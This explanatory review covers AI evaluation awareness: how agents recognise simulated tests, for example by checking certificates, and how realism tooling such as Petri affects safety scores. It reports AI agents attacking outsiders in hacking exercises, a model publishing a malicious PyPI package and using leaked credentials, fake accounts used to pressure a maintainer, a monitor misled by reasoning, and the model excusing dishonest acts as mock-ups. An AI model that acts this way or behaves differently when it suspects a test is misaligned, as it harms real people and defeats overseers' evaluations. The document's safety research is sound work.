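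Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios, covering behaviour such as deception and flattery, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies will see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 scenarios and 38 kinds of behaviour to score.

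Petri can explore far more situations than people could build by hand. But one model writes nearly everything the agent sees, and capable agents often become suspicious. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) follows Souly's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) in separating suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. Contradictory goals and access to secret files may seem odd to an agent, but the test may need both. Inconsistent tool responses and implausible users serve no purpose, so researchers can remove them.

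The Petri team added a filter that sends unrealistic auditor messages back for rewriting, and gave the scenarios more background detail. Together, the changes reduced signs that Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The team attributes this to some models missing the opportunities for bad behaviour, which now came later and were surrounded by routine material. A more realistic test can therefore make an agent look safer just because the agent didn't notice a chance to misbehave.

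### Making the test harder to recognise

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A judge then compared pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and tried to pick out the test. The "realism win rate" is how often the judge mistakes the test for real use, so 50% would mean the judge did no better than chance. In coding tasks that the agent could pass only by cheating, the real materials raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often with the real materials as without them.

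Real materials helped much less when the situation itself was strange. In one scenario, the agent learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate from near zero to 15.0%, and adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

Newer models are harder to fool. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the auditor drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the model under test criticises them and chooses the most realistic. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the test more than 90% of the time.

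The added realism also changed what the tests measured, so neither the original nor the realistic version gives the correct score. Scores for worrying behaviour rose for the Claude models and fell for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's original score came mostly from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after it found blatant wrongdoing and had nobody to report it to. The realistic versions rarely created that situation. The Claude models more often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work.

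Simulating ordinary use can avoid much of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured three signs that GPT-5.2 recognised a test. In simulated deployments, all three occurred at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations, far closer than in most traditional tests. This approach works better for common problems than for rare ones, because ordinary conversations seldom put an agent in a position to do serious harm.

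### How an agent can tell

Simple clues can suggest that an environment is simulated. The records may be too tidy, the password the agent needs may be in the first file it opens, two tools may give different dates, or a customer may answer every question in full sentences.

Some things are also very hard for a language model to fake. A website proves its identity with a certificate that carries a digital signature, and a model can't calculate a valid signature by predicting text. An agent can therefore check the certificate to test whether a website is real, but in a simulation the checking tool is simulated too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran hacking exercises in which a language model simulated the internet. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that it should check whether a certificate was valid. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi,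 Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another run, Claude Mythos 5 took a simulated certificate as proof that it had reached the real GitHub.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Four open models had AUROC scores between 0.78 and 0.81. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. But when Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate real coding sessions for realism, it sometimes confidently labelled them as tests.

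### Errors in both directions

An agent may behave better in a simulated environment than it would in real use if it suspects a safety test, or worse if it thinks nothing is real and so nobody can get hurt.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, contains an example of each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of dangerous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a test, and in 39% when it didn't. The tasks that looked like tests may also have been more obviously dangerous, so this doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that the correct response might be to refuse. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

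AISI's exercises show how much this can matter. In each of the 100 scenarios, AISI gave the agent a target to attack and measured whether it also attacked outsiders, such as the people who maintain open-source software. The second column of figures shows the share of runs in which the agent stated in its reasoning that its tool results were made up.

| Agent | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that tool results were made up |
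|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A simple calculation gives the range of possible attack rates in the runs where the agent didn't say this. If r is the overall attack rate and s the share of runs with such a statement, the rate in the remaining runs lies between

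(r − s)/(1 − s) and r/(1 − s)

or between 0 and 1 where the formula goes outside those limits. For Mythos 5, with s at no more than 0.1, the range is 56% to 67%, so its high score can't be due to runs in which it saw through the tools. For GPT-6 Astra, the range is 0% to 100%. It might attack in all of the other runs or in none of them, and the published totals can't tell these cases apart.

Even this may understate how often the agents were suspicious, because an agent can be suspicious without writing it down. Most of the models also questioned, in a majority of runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated, which is reasonable in a hacking exercise.

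The low scores are doubtful for the opposite reason. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible safety test in only 2% of runs, much less often than the reasoning of Anthropic's later models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

Developers now report such suspicion when they release a model, but not always in a way that helps readers interpret the test results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes how the model was tested, includes a search of the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test and that this influenced a choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the search found such signs in 43% of automated audits, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of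 whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the card's other results for this effect.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentioned being tested during safety tests with how often it did so on prompts from actual use. The rates were about the same for most of the tests, except for one that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. This comparison is a useful check on whether a test looks contrived, but the report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

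### Told that nothing was real

AI agents have already caused damage by treating real systems as simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts described a fictional scenario with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on.

The commands in these incidents actually ran, and the websites outside the exercise were real. No language model was simulating the environment, so the incidents are not evidence about the quality of simulators, but they are relevant to how agents behave when told that nothing is real.

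The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which had to steal a secret from a fictional company. It read that an employee regularly installed a certain Python package, and found that nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the public site for such packages. It published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them scanners that security firms use to check new packages. One scanner leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that security firm's live database.

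Throughout the incident, the model generally described the internet as simulated in its reasoning. It once remarked that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but rejected the idea in the next step. Anthropic later showed each tool response on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged that 79% of the responses came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as pointing to real systems only three times, or in about 1% of its actions.

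Anthropic also replayed the run from the moment before the model committed to its plan, with changed evidence. Hints that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. When told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

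Timing also mattered. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. So a test in which an agent obeys an instruction it has just read is weak evidence that it will still obey hours later.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation doesn't explain every incident. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from 69% to 23%.

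In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, reasoning that Claude believed its targets were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The model's explanation also misled a safety monitor, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

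Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was a mock-up. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Such episodes became rarer as training went on, so they don't show that training taught the habit. Still, anyone who trains agents in simulated shops has reason to look for it, because an agent that learns to ignore consequences there may ignore them elsewhere.

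### Replaying an incident in simulation

Simulators were useful for investigating a similar incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of AISI's own hacking tests. AISI had deliberately given these tests internet access. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

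Järviniemi and colleagues resumed this run from just before the attack, with a language model now writing every tool response. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 runs.

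A simulated test is well suited to this kind of question. The researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same, so the comparison can be informative even if the simulator makes attacks more or less likely overall. The comparison would not be informative if the agent recognized the simulation in every condition, which is why they left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment.

Absolute rates are harder to interpret. Anthropic built its own simulated version of the incidents, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that its surroundings or the people in them were fake. But Mythos 5 had written the same about the real internet, so an agent's claim to be in a simulation does little to excuse harmful behaviour, even when the claim is correct. Järviniemi and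 colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a problem.

None of Anthropic's tests before release had given any sign of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. More convincing tool responses would not have helped, because nobody had thought of the scenario.
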